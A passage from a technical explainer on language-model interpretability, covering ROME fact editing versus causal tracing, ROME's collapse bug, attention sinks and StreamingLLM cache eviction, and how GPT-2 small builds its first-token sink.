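These figures slightly overstate the case, because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. Rephrased prompts left much more room for improvement. On those, the layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing score raised this to only 30.3 per cent. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

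Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task for this comparison, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, some much closer to what causal tracing does. The table shows the percentage of variation in edit success explained by the layer alone, then by the layer and tracing score together.

| Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
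| Restore the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Erase the correct answer | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Strengthen the correct answer | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Force the correct answer although noise hides the subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

The tracing score added at most 3.2 percentage points even in the last row, where the input and goal match those of causal tracing.

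### Which inference fails

A successful edit at one layer does not show that the model stored the fact there. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer without changing the weights that supplied "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME often overrides information from other layers in this way. For many facts in GPT-J, causal tracing found the strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed the model's answers.

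A strong trace at a layer also doesn't make that layer the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a representation carries information about the answer, which is a different question from where an edit can control the answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how changing activations along a chosen direction can alter the output through a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. They link this to rank-one edits of facts, which could likewise succeed by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using, so a successful edit may not show where the fact is stored.

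Hase and colleagues still accept part of the storage hypothesis, that middle and early MLPs at the subject's last token play a role in recall, and on average ROME does work best at that token. Edits also succeed at many layers, which fits the conjecture that any middle MLP *could* store any fact. But because so many layers work, we can't tell from a successful edit which layer stores a particular fact.

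More recent work confirms that MLPs can store facts in principle. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) builds MLPs that contain a chosen table of facts and puts them into small transformers, which can then use them to recall those facts. The task is artificial, and the transformers needed restrictions such as the removal of residual connections, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 learned to store facts this way.

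### Later work on choosing a layer

Individual traces may be too unstable to identify a layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the traced layer from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if each fact is stored in a single layer, at most one of the layers traced for it can be correct.

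The best layer to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a corrected version of ROME to search for the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, editing each fact at its own best layer gave 100 per cent accuracy on the edited prompts, while using the best single layer for all facts gave 98.7 per cent. The layer that causal tracing selected gave 94.2 per cent, and one selected using gradients gave 95.9 per cent. Tracing was better than choosing a layer at random, so it is a usable guide to roughly where to edit.

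Edit success can match tracing effects much more closely when both are averaged over facts than when facts are compared individually. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the two across the layers of two models that fill in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. Neither result conflicts with that of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts.

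ROME might also work better in certain layers for a reason unrelated to where facts are stored. According to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), ROME edits succeed on the original prompt in most layers but generalise much worse to rephrased prompts in the higher ones. The paper's hypothesis is that rephrasing changes the subject's key more in those layers, so the key no longer matches the one in the edit. If so, the peak at layer 18 might partly reflect where keys are stable.

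### What happens to the old fact

In one sense ROME erases nothing, because subtracting the matrix it adds restores the original model exactly. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) showed that the old answers can return even without subtracting that matrix. They used many edited copies of GPT-2 XL to train a single mask, which sets 10 per cent of the edited layer's weights to zero. On facts not used in training, the mask raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the old answer from about 0.2 to 82 per cent. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

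The edits also had an unnaturally strong effect. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, while edited models gave the new answers an average of 0.87. The edited MLP's contribution to the answer's logit was 35 times its normal size, and later attention layers also contributed far more than usual. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits hijack attention and suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it.

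The measurements don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. They show what attention layers write towards each answer, not where the heads attend. If the edited MLP had made the subject's vector stronger, a head that attended to the subject exactly as before would still write more towards the new answer.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) also found, in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, that middle and late attention layers promoted the new answer after an edit, while MLPs in GPT-2 XL added little. The three-step account of recall would predict this, because in that account the edit changes the vector at the subject and attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. The finding is therefore weak evidence against storage in MLPs.

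Behavioural tests give a better reason to doubt that ROME replaces a fact as learning would. Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits to GPT-2 XL and found that ROME always produced the new answer on the original prompt. Its success rate fell to 36 per cent with one kind of prompt that cast doubt on the new answer, and to 7 per cent with another. On a different set of 120 edits, it scored 22 per cent on one test that required combining the new fact with others, and zero on a second such test.

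Some edited models may give the new answer regardless of what the question means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated versions of the edited statements, where the new answer should no longer appear. The models often gave it anyway, and the paper attributes much of the apparent success of editing to shortcuts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines the opposite failure, in which an edited model returns to the original answer. It traces some of these cases to particular late attention heads that bring the original fact back to the last position. Disabling these heads reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

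### Single edits that wreck the model

A few ROME edits leave the model unable to produce sensible text after a single change. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied these edits in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the worst of them raised perplexity on a set of test texts from 69 to about 26,000, while the worst of 1,000 ordinary edits raised it to only 74.

The immediate cause was a mistake in ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found it independently. The derivation uses one key throughout, but the code mixed the averaged key $k_*$ with the key $k_u$ that the subject has when no text precedes it:

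$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_u}$$

Usually the two keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm. If they differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, if $k_u$ is $(1, -0.2)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, the denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the new value for Pike Place Market changes from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(-3, 10)$. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues measured an average denominator of 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for ordinary edits.

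In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of the subjects that caused collapse were single tokens at the start of the prompt. Adding a prefix moves such a subject out of the first position, so the averaged key doesn't capture what happens there.

### Why the first token's key is different

Yang and colleagues found nothing unusual about the subjects themselves. In ordinary prompts too, the first token had a key unlike those of later tokens, and putting random text before the problem subjects made their keys normal. First-token keys were also very similar to one another, whatever the word. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. This gap appeared after layer 8.

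To see whether position embeddings were responsible, Yang and colleagues exchanged them in two experiments on GPT-2 XL:

- They gave first-token subjects the position embedding of the second token. Average perplexity after the edit fell from about 19,900 to 1,400, which is a large improvement but still a broken model.
- They took ordinary edits whose subject was the second token and gave that token the first position's embedding. Average perplexity rose from 69 to about 39,700, though some of these edits remained almost harmless, with a perplexity as low as 81.

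The position embedding therefore matters in GPT-2 XL but isn't the whole explanation. In GPT-J, neither change had the corresponding effect. Yang and colleagues suggest another factor, which is that the first token can attend only to itself. In the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can attend in both directions, the first token's representation looked normal.

Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b did not collapse after these edits because their tokenisers put a special token before the text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed that special token, these models collapsed too.

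### Repairing ROME

Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity among the cases that had previously collapsed was 71, but only 5 per cent of those edits took effect. The corrected method stores the new fact under an ordinary key, while the test prompt begins with the subject and produces the unusual key. Putting random text before the test prompt raised the success rate to 100 per cent. But only 17 per cent of these edits generalised to rephrased prompts, and a user would have to add such text to every question that begins with the subject.

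Gupta and colleagues tested the same correction, which they call r-ROME, and a version called p-ROME that uses the key without prefixes throughout. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the overall scores were 89.4 for the original code, 89.2 for r-ROME and 87.2 for p-ROME. Collapse cases are rare, so they have little effect on these averages.

The difference appears when edits accumulate, because one collapse ruins all the edits that follow. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the original code scored 57.5, r-ROME 80.2 and p-ROME 75.6. Even with r-ROME, the model's other abilities gradually declined.

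Standard tests can also miss the damage caused by many edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines when a model relies on its own memory and when it relies on a retrieved document. Editing a thousand facts made models much worse at judging when to rely on a document about facts that had not been edited, although their accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning stayed the same.

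Gupta and colleagues describe the collapse as an artefact of the code, and they are right about the enormous updates. But using a consistent formula leaves the first token's key just as unusual. First-token keys are so alike that an edit stored under one of them would probably affect the first token of almost any text. That could be a problem for p-ROME when the subject comes first, though Gupta and colleagues don't report results for these cases separately.

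### The possible link to attention sinks

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues mention attention sinks. Yang and colleagues call the first token's behaviour a broader issue that needs further study. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports a closely related experiment on the same model, GPT-2 XL. Replacing the first position embedding with one from another position greatly weakened the sink at the first token. Swapping the two embeddings moved the sink to the other position.

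In GPT-2 XL, removing the first position's embedding from the first token weakens both the attention sink and the collapse, and giving that embedding to a later token can produce either one there. The simplest explanation is that both come from the unusual state the model builds at its first position, where massive activations also occur. This link is inferred from two separate studies, neither of which measured both attention and editing keys on the same tokens.

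## Removing the first tokens from the attention cache

GPT-2 XL builds an unusual state at its first position, whatever word is there. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens in much larger models when later tokens lose access to that position. The researchers wanted chatbots to handle conversations of any length without running out of memory. When they discarded the oldest tokens from the attention cache, the models broke down as soon as the very first ones were gone. Keeping just the first four tokens prevented this. The resulting method, StreamingLLM, was built to solve an engineering problem, but comparing models with and without those four tokens is also an ablation of the attention sink.

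### The KV cache and its cost

A language model generates text one token at a time. Because of the causal mask, a new token can't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program stores them in a KV cache and computes only those of the new token. In GPT-2 small, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, with a 64-number key and a 64-number value for each of the 144 heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 17 GB for a text of 128K (131,072) tokens.

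If $T$ is the length of the text and $L$ the number of tokens the cache may hold, there are several ways to run the model:

- Dense attention keeps every token. The total attention work grows with $T^2$, and the cache never stops growing.
- Window attention keeps only the $L$ most recent tokens, so the work grows with $TL$ and memory stays constant.
- A sliding window with recomputation also uses only recent tokens, but at every step it discards the cache and reruns the model on them as if they were a complete text. The work grows with $TL^2$.
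- StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent $L-4$, at the same cost as window attention.

Xiao and colleagues compared them by perplexity. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the right tokens in a two-token text, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that always chose evenly among four options. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 19 per cent for the right token, and a perplexity of 5,158 to 0.02 per cent.

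### Four tokens that prevent the collapse

The table shows what Xiao and colleagues found for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache.

| Method | What the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | Everything | 5,641 |
| Window attention | 1,024 recent tokens | 5,158 |
| Recomputation | Recent tokens, reprocessed at each step | 5.43 |
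| StreamingLLM | First 4 and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.40 |
| StreamingLLM with line breaks | 4 line breaks and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.60 |

Dense attention also fails here, but it fails because the book is far longer than the 4,096 tokens Llama-2 was built to handle.

Like window attention, recomputation has no access to the start of the book, yet its perplexity is almost the same as StreamingLLM's. Missing information from the start of the book therefore can't be why window attention fails. Each rerun also creates a new first token, which can presumably act as the sink. However, on a book of this length, recomputation does about 16 times as much attention computation as dense attention.

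In the last row, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, so they concluded that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. However, line breaks may be an easier test than four random nouns would have been. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, lists delimiters and words with little meaning among the tokens that commonly become sinks.

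### How many first tokens a model needs

Xiao and colleagues then varied the number of first tokens in the cache while keeping its total size fixed. They measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of text from books. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
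| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports that keeping the first one or two tokens in the cache doesn't fully restore performance, and that keeping four generally does. In the paper's results, this is true only of Llama-2-7B. The other three models recover completely with one token, and Pythia-12B performs best with just one.

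Xiao and colleagues say the models need several initial tokens because they had no consistent first token during training. Llama-2's developers put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so a chunk usually began with a more or less random token. But Xiao and colleagues say the other models also lacked a consistent first token, so this doesn't explain why those models need only one.

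The damage also varies between models. Removing the first tokens from the cache raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity about 350-fold, but Falcon-7B's by only half.

### Why the other weights grow

In all but the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives the first token more than half of its attention. Evicting the first token removes its term from the softmax denominator, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

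The numbers below are an invented example for a head with five tokens in its cache. The exponentiated scores add up to 100 before eviction and 40 after.

| Token | Exponentiated score | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | evicted |
| Recent token A | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Recent token B | 10 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Recent token C | 6 | −1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
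| Recent token D | 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.60) = 2.5$, and so does the head's output, from 0.86 to 2.15. The recent tokens keep the same ranking, but the head now writes far more into the residual stream than the layers above it normally receive. For the heads in GPT-2 small that give the first token more than 97 per cent of their attention, the factor would be over 33.

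*PeekKV* (2026) derives the exact change in a head's output when one token leaves the cache. If the token had weight $A$ and value $v$, and the output was $o$, the change is

$$\Delta o = \frac{A}{1-A}\,(o - v)$$

In the example this is $1.5 \times 0.86 = 1.29$, the difference between the two outputs. The formula also implies that eviction is harmless when the token has little weight or its value is close to what the head was already writing. A sink meets neither condition if the head attends to it heavily and also picks up something different from other tokens.

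Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* that even a small error spreads and grows from layer to layer, because each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's output. This could explain how a moderate change in individual heads raises perplexity into the thousands.

*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) distinguishes setting a token's value to zero, which leaves its key in the softmax denominator, from evicting the token, which removes both its key and value and renormalises the attention weights on the remaining tokens. In the example, zeroing the first token's value would change nothing because that value is already zero. Evicting the token is the same as an attention knockout applied to every head in every layer at once.

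In a real model, eviction also removes whatever the sink's value contributed. Cunningham and Cirone's results suggest that this value matters too, so the change in the softmax denominator may not account for all the damage. The perplexity figures for StreamingLLM don't separate the two effects.

### The algorithm

StreamingLLM needs no retraining. With a cache of 1,024 tokens it works as follows:

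1. Store keys and values as usual until the cache is full.
2. For each new token after that, discard the oldest token other than the first four.
3. Number the tokens by their place in the cache, starting from 0.
4. Use these numbers as positions when computing attention.

Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 of a text because tokens 4 and 5 have been removed. When token 9 arrives, the eight tokens get positions 0 to 7, so the model treats token 9 as if it were at position 7. However long the text becomes, no position exceeds the size of the cache.

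This renumbering requires a model that encodes relative positions, meaning the distance between two tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia use, rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns by 10 degrees per position, the query of token 9 turns by 90 degrees and the key of token 6 by 60. The rotations affect their dot product only through the difference, 30 degrees. After renumbering, the two tokens are at positions 7 and 4, so the query turns by 70 degrees and the key by 40, and the difference is still 30. But the distance from token 9 to the last of the four sinks shrinks from six positions to four.

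Because a token's position in the cache changes as older tokens are removed, StreamingLLM stores each key before rotation and rotates all the keys again at every step. MPT, like BLOOM, uses ALiBi, which penalizes attention by distance, so StreamingLLM only has to recalculate the penalties from the new distances.

The renumbering matters mainly for texts longer than the model's training length, though Xiao and colleagues call it crucial. *LLMs Know What to Drop* (2025) describes a version of StreamingLLM that keeps each token's original position. In *KV-Fold* (2026), Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues ran such a version on Llama-3.1-8B with 128K-token texts, the longest the model was designed for, and prediction error stayed under control. A sink can apparently still work from more than 100,000 tokens away if the model has learned to handle such distances.

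### Why GPT-2 can't use it directly

GPT-2 adds absolute position embeddings to the residual stream before the first layer, so every stored key and value already includes position information. A program can give a new position to a RoPE key cached before rotation, but changing the position in a stored GPT-2 key requires rerunning the model. GPT-2 also has no embedding for any position past the 1,024th.

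Recomputation avoids both problems because each rerun gives the oldest remaining token the first position's embedding. In GPT-2, that embedding is also the main cause of the sink.

Xiao and colleagues reported results for Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia, so their perplexity figures are not direct evidence about GPT-2. The best evidence that GPT-2 needs its first token is still that GPT-2 XL performed worse when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to that token.

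### Four million tokens, but no longer memory

Xiao and colleagues joined 100 books into one text and ran StreamingLLM over more than 4 million tokens. Perplexity stayed stable in models from all four families, including Llama-2-70B. On one GPU, StreamingLLM produced each token up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputation. This advantage grows with cache size because the computation per token rises linearly for StreamingLLM and quadratically for recomputation. StreamingLLM has no such speed advantage over plain window attention, which requires about the same amount of computation.

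StreamingLLM also preserved the ability to answer questions. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat got 91.4 per cent right with StreamingLLM and 0.1 per cent right with window attention. It got 91.3 per cent right when it was given each question separately.

But the model can't look up anything that has left the cache. In another test, Xiao and colleagues asked about information that had appeared a set distance earlier. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, accuracy was 75.3 per cent at a distance of 1,840 tokens and zero at 2,300. Doubling the cache raised accuracy at 2,300 tokens to 61.6 per cent, but accuracy was zero at 4,600.

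StreamingLLM can do worse than cutting out the middle of a document. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 when given the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens, but 11.6 with StreamingLLM, which kept the first four tokens and the most recent 3,496. Four tokens are enough to serve as sinks but contain almost none of the story. Keeping 1,750 tokens from the start raised StreamingLLM's score to 18.2.

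Nadali and colleagues confirmed this limit on Llama-3.1-8B. They hid a five-digit number in a text of 128K tokens, ran StreamingLLM with a cache of 1,024 tokens, and then asked the model for the number. The model found it in all three trials when it was near the end of the text, and in none when it was outside the cache. With their own method and the full history in memory, the model found the number in nearly every trial, but the cache took 17.18 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for StreamingLLM.

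Perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, was about 14.3 for StreamingLLM and 11.7 for the full history, a modest gap for a model that had lost more than 99 per cent of the text. Most next tokens depend on recent context, so perplexity can be low even when a particular fact is no longer in the cache.

Information from tokens that have left the cache may still get through indirectly. A recent token's stored vectors can reflect older tokens it attended to before they were removed, and a chain of such steps across layers can reach further back than the window. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a 128-token window that included four sinks. On one retrieval test, the model found the hidden item in 33 per cent of texts of about 1,000 tokens and 9 per cent of texts of about 4,000. If the items were spread evenly,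 the window would have covered only about 12 and 3 per cent of them, so some information may have been relayed from outside it, but any such relay evidently fades with distance.

### Use and later competitors

Software companies adopted StreamingLLM quickly. Intel added it to its software in October 2023, Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a retrospective by the first author. The Hugging Face blog post *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* reproduced the main effect by having Llama-2-7B write up to 10,000 tokens. The model lost fluency after about 1,000 tokens with window attention and about 1,900 with dense attention, but stayed fluent to the end with attention sinks. In a separate test with hundreds of chat prompts, the sinks helped Llama-2-7B-chat but did not prevent every failure.

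Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that the method still does well on short tasks. With a window of only 64 tokens, including four sinks, models kept an average of 99.0 per cent of their score across six benchmarks, and 93.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Many of the benchmark questions are short enough for a small window to cover much of the prompt. QwQ-32B's results match the unmodified model's to the last decimal on all six benchmarks, which suggests an error in that run.

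Tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning need a much larger window. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.6 per cent with full attention, zero with a 64-token window and 41.7 per cent with a 512-token window. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.7 per cent with 64 tokens and 49.2 per cent with 512, nearly matching its 50.8 per cent with full attention.

Later methods choose which middle tokens to keep instead of discarding them all. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) describes several. H2O and Scissorhands rank tokens by the attention they have accumulated, and PyramidKV gives different layers caches of different sizes. According to *MomentKV* (2026), they all renormalise attention over the tokens they keep, as StreamingLLM does. Practical methods understandably rely on rules of thumb, since Geh and colleagues proved that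 deciding whether a cache of a given size can keep a head's output within a set error is NP-complete, even for a single step.

*ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) compared ten methods on texts of about 8,000 tokens with room for about 2,000 in the cache. In Llama 3.1-8B, StreamingLLM kept 40.1 per cent of the full-cache score, while the best method, which ranks tokens by the length of their keys, kept 91.8 per cent. The paper's own method ranks tokens by how far their values lie from the average value in the cache. This ranking follows from the formula for $\Delta o$ if we assume equal weights because we know nothing about future attention, since $o$ is then the average value. The method kept 88.1 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and did best in six of seven newer models with weaker sinks.

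Sinks have almost disappeared in some of those models. In Llama 3, 86 to 90 per cent of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, but in Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the share was close to zero. GPT-OSS-20B and the model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) both have a learned substitute for the sink built into their softmax. Park and colleagues argue that there is less reason to protect the first tokens in models without strong sinks. However, every method in their comparison kept the first token, so the results don't show whether these models can do without it. StreamingLLM scored 42.9 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, about as badly as in Llama 3.1-8B, which suggests that it does worse than the other methods mainly because it discards useful text.

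### Evidence about heads and tasks

StreamingLLM treats all heads alike, so its success doesn't show which heads can manage with a small cache. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, tested this by giving each set of keys and values a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{sinks and recent tokens only}$$

Training changed only the gates, not the model's weights. It rewarded low gates but penalised any change in the model's final hidden state while the model repeated ten passkeys hidden in a long text. Heads whose gates stayed high are retrieval heads, which need the full cache. The others are streaming heads.

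On a long-context retrieval test, a model in which every head has its own keys and values, as in GPT-2, needed only 25 per cent of its heads to keep the full cache to perform about as well as with full attention. A model in which groups of heads share keys and values needed 50 per cent. Many heads can therefore do without the middle of a text, at least for this kind of task. However, during training, streaming heads could attend to the first 128 tokens and the 256 most recent ones, far more than four sinks. A head that seems dispensable for repeating passkeys may also matter for other tasks.

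None of this shows what any head does in the indirect-object or factual task. Those prompts are so short that StreamingLLM would never evict anything from them. If someone removed "When" from the cache in the Mary and John sentence and the logit difference fell, the most likely reason would be that the Name Movers and other heads had lost the token where they put attention they don't need elsewhere. The drop wouldn't show that "When" helps the model choose "Mary".

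## How GPT-2 produces its attention sink

"When" attracts attention in the Mary and John prompt because it comes first. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small turns the first position into a sink. The first layer's MLP turns the first position embedding into very large values at three of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. In later layers, heads use those values to compute a key that matches a constant vector in every query. Most queries therefore favour the first token, whatever the word is.

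In the unaltered model, an average of 0.563 of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to position 1, compared with about 0.034 if it had been spread evenly. The average excludes tokens in the first half because the earliest ones have few positions to attend to, and including them would inflate the figure.

### The part of the score that all queries share

Earlier formulas for the attention score left out the biases, which are learned constant vectors that GPT-2 adds to every query and key. With $x$ as the normalised residual stream, the full definitions are

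$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$$

and their dot product has four terms:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms don't involve the target position $j$, so they add the same amount to the score of every token that a query could attend to. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both terms cancel, and the key bias has no effect on where a head attends. The first term depends on both tokens, so it allows a head to attend to different tokens for different queries.

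The third term, $\Delta_j = b_Q^\top W_K x_j$, depends only on the target token $j$, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query. Since GPT-2 divides scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ before exponentiating, the term multiplies the token's exponentiated score by $e^{\Delta_j/8}$. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) deliberately adds a term of this kind to the attention formula by having each head compute one extra score per token, which all queries share. GPT-2's query bias produces such a score without a separate parameter.

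Ran-Milo and colleagues computed $\Delta_j$ for every position and head in layers 4 to 11. The values for position 1 were far higher than those for other positions, with a clear gap between the two groups.

### From a position embedding to three huge values

To find out why $\Delta_1$ is so large, they looked at what the first layer does with a position embedding $p_i$. They defined the effective positional encoding as the embedding plus the first MLP's response to it:

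$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i)$$

This is an approximation, because an MLP is not linear and normally receives the position embedding mixed with a word. They therefore ran the MLP on real tokens with and without position embeddings and compared the difference in its output with $\mathrm{EPE}_i$. At position 1, the cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The median was above 0.82 at every position. When they also included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median at position 1 fell to 0.76.

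A few large coordinates alone can produce a high cosine similarity. For example, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that three coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between tokens in GPT-2's final layer. The 0.99 similarity is therefore good evidence that the approximation is right about the largest values, which matter most for explaining the sink, but much weaker evidence about the other coordinates.

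In $\mathrm{EPE}_1$, those values are at coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. They are examples of massive activations, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

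The three coordinates produce a sink only if the heads respond to them. The product $b_Q^\top W_K$ is a list of 768 weights, one for each coordinate of the stream, and $\Delta_j$ is the weighted sum of the stream's coordinates at position $j$. In almost all layers, these weights are largest at the coordinates where $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ is large. The key a head would compute from $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ alone also points strongly along the query bias, while the keys from the other positions' encodings mostly point away from it.

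### What normalisation does to a huge value

Heads receive these values only after normalisation. Suppose coordinate 447 is 3,000, about the value it reaches in GPT-2 small, and the other 767 coordinates are around 2 in size. The standard deviation is then about 108, almost entirely because of the one huge value. Dividing by it leaves 27.7 at coordinate 447 and about 0.02 elsewhere (ignoring the learned scale and shift), so the information about the word in the other coordinates almost disappears.

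If a head's weight on coordinate 447 were 1.2, an invented figure, this value would contribute 33 to $\Delta_1$. Dividing by 8 gives 4.2, and raising the first token's score by that amount multiplies its exponential by about 64. If the scores were otherwise equal, the fortieth token would give position 1 about 62 per cent of its attention and each of the other 39 positions about 1 per cent.

Doubling the massive activation to 6,000 would change very little, because the standard deviation would double too and coordinate 447 would still normalise to 27.7. This may be why the activation's exact size seems unimportant. When a researcher continued training the released GPT-2 small, the value fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000, which would also normalise to about 27.7.

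### The interventions

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the pathway by changing one part of the model at a time and measuring attention to position 1 again.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position 1 | Share kept | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% | Baseline |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% | Rules out the word as the cause |
| Give position 1 the second position embedding | 0.017 | 3.0% | The first position embedding is essential |
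| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5% | Rules out the causal mask as the main cause |
| Swap the processed position signal between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% | Rules out the raw embedding as sufficient |
| Swap the raw position signal at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% | Later layers don't depend on this component |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50.3% | Rules out a full sink from attention layers alone |
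| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% | The bias supports more than half of the sink |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65.2% | These coordinates support about a third of it |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% | Rules out a general effect of losing three coordinates |

The two swaps take place at the output of the first MLP. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be that output at the first two positions, and let $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ be vectors of length one in the directions of $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ and $\mathrm{EPE}_2$. With $\alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1$,

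$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\hat u_1 + \alpha\hat u_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha\hat u_1 - \alpha\hat u_2$$

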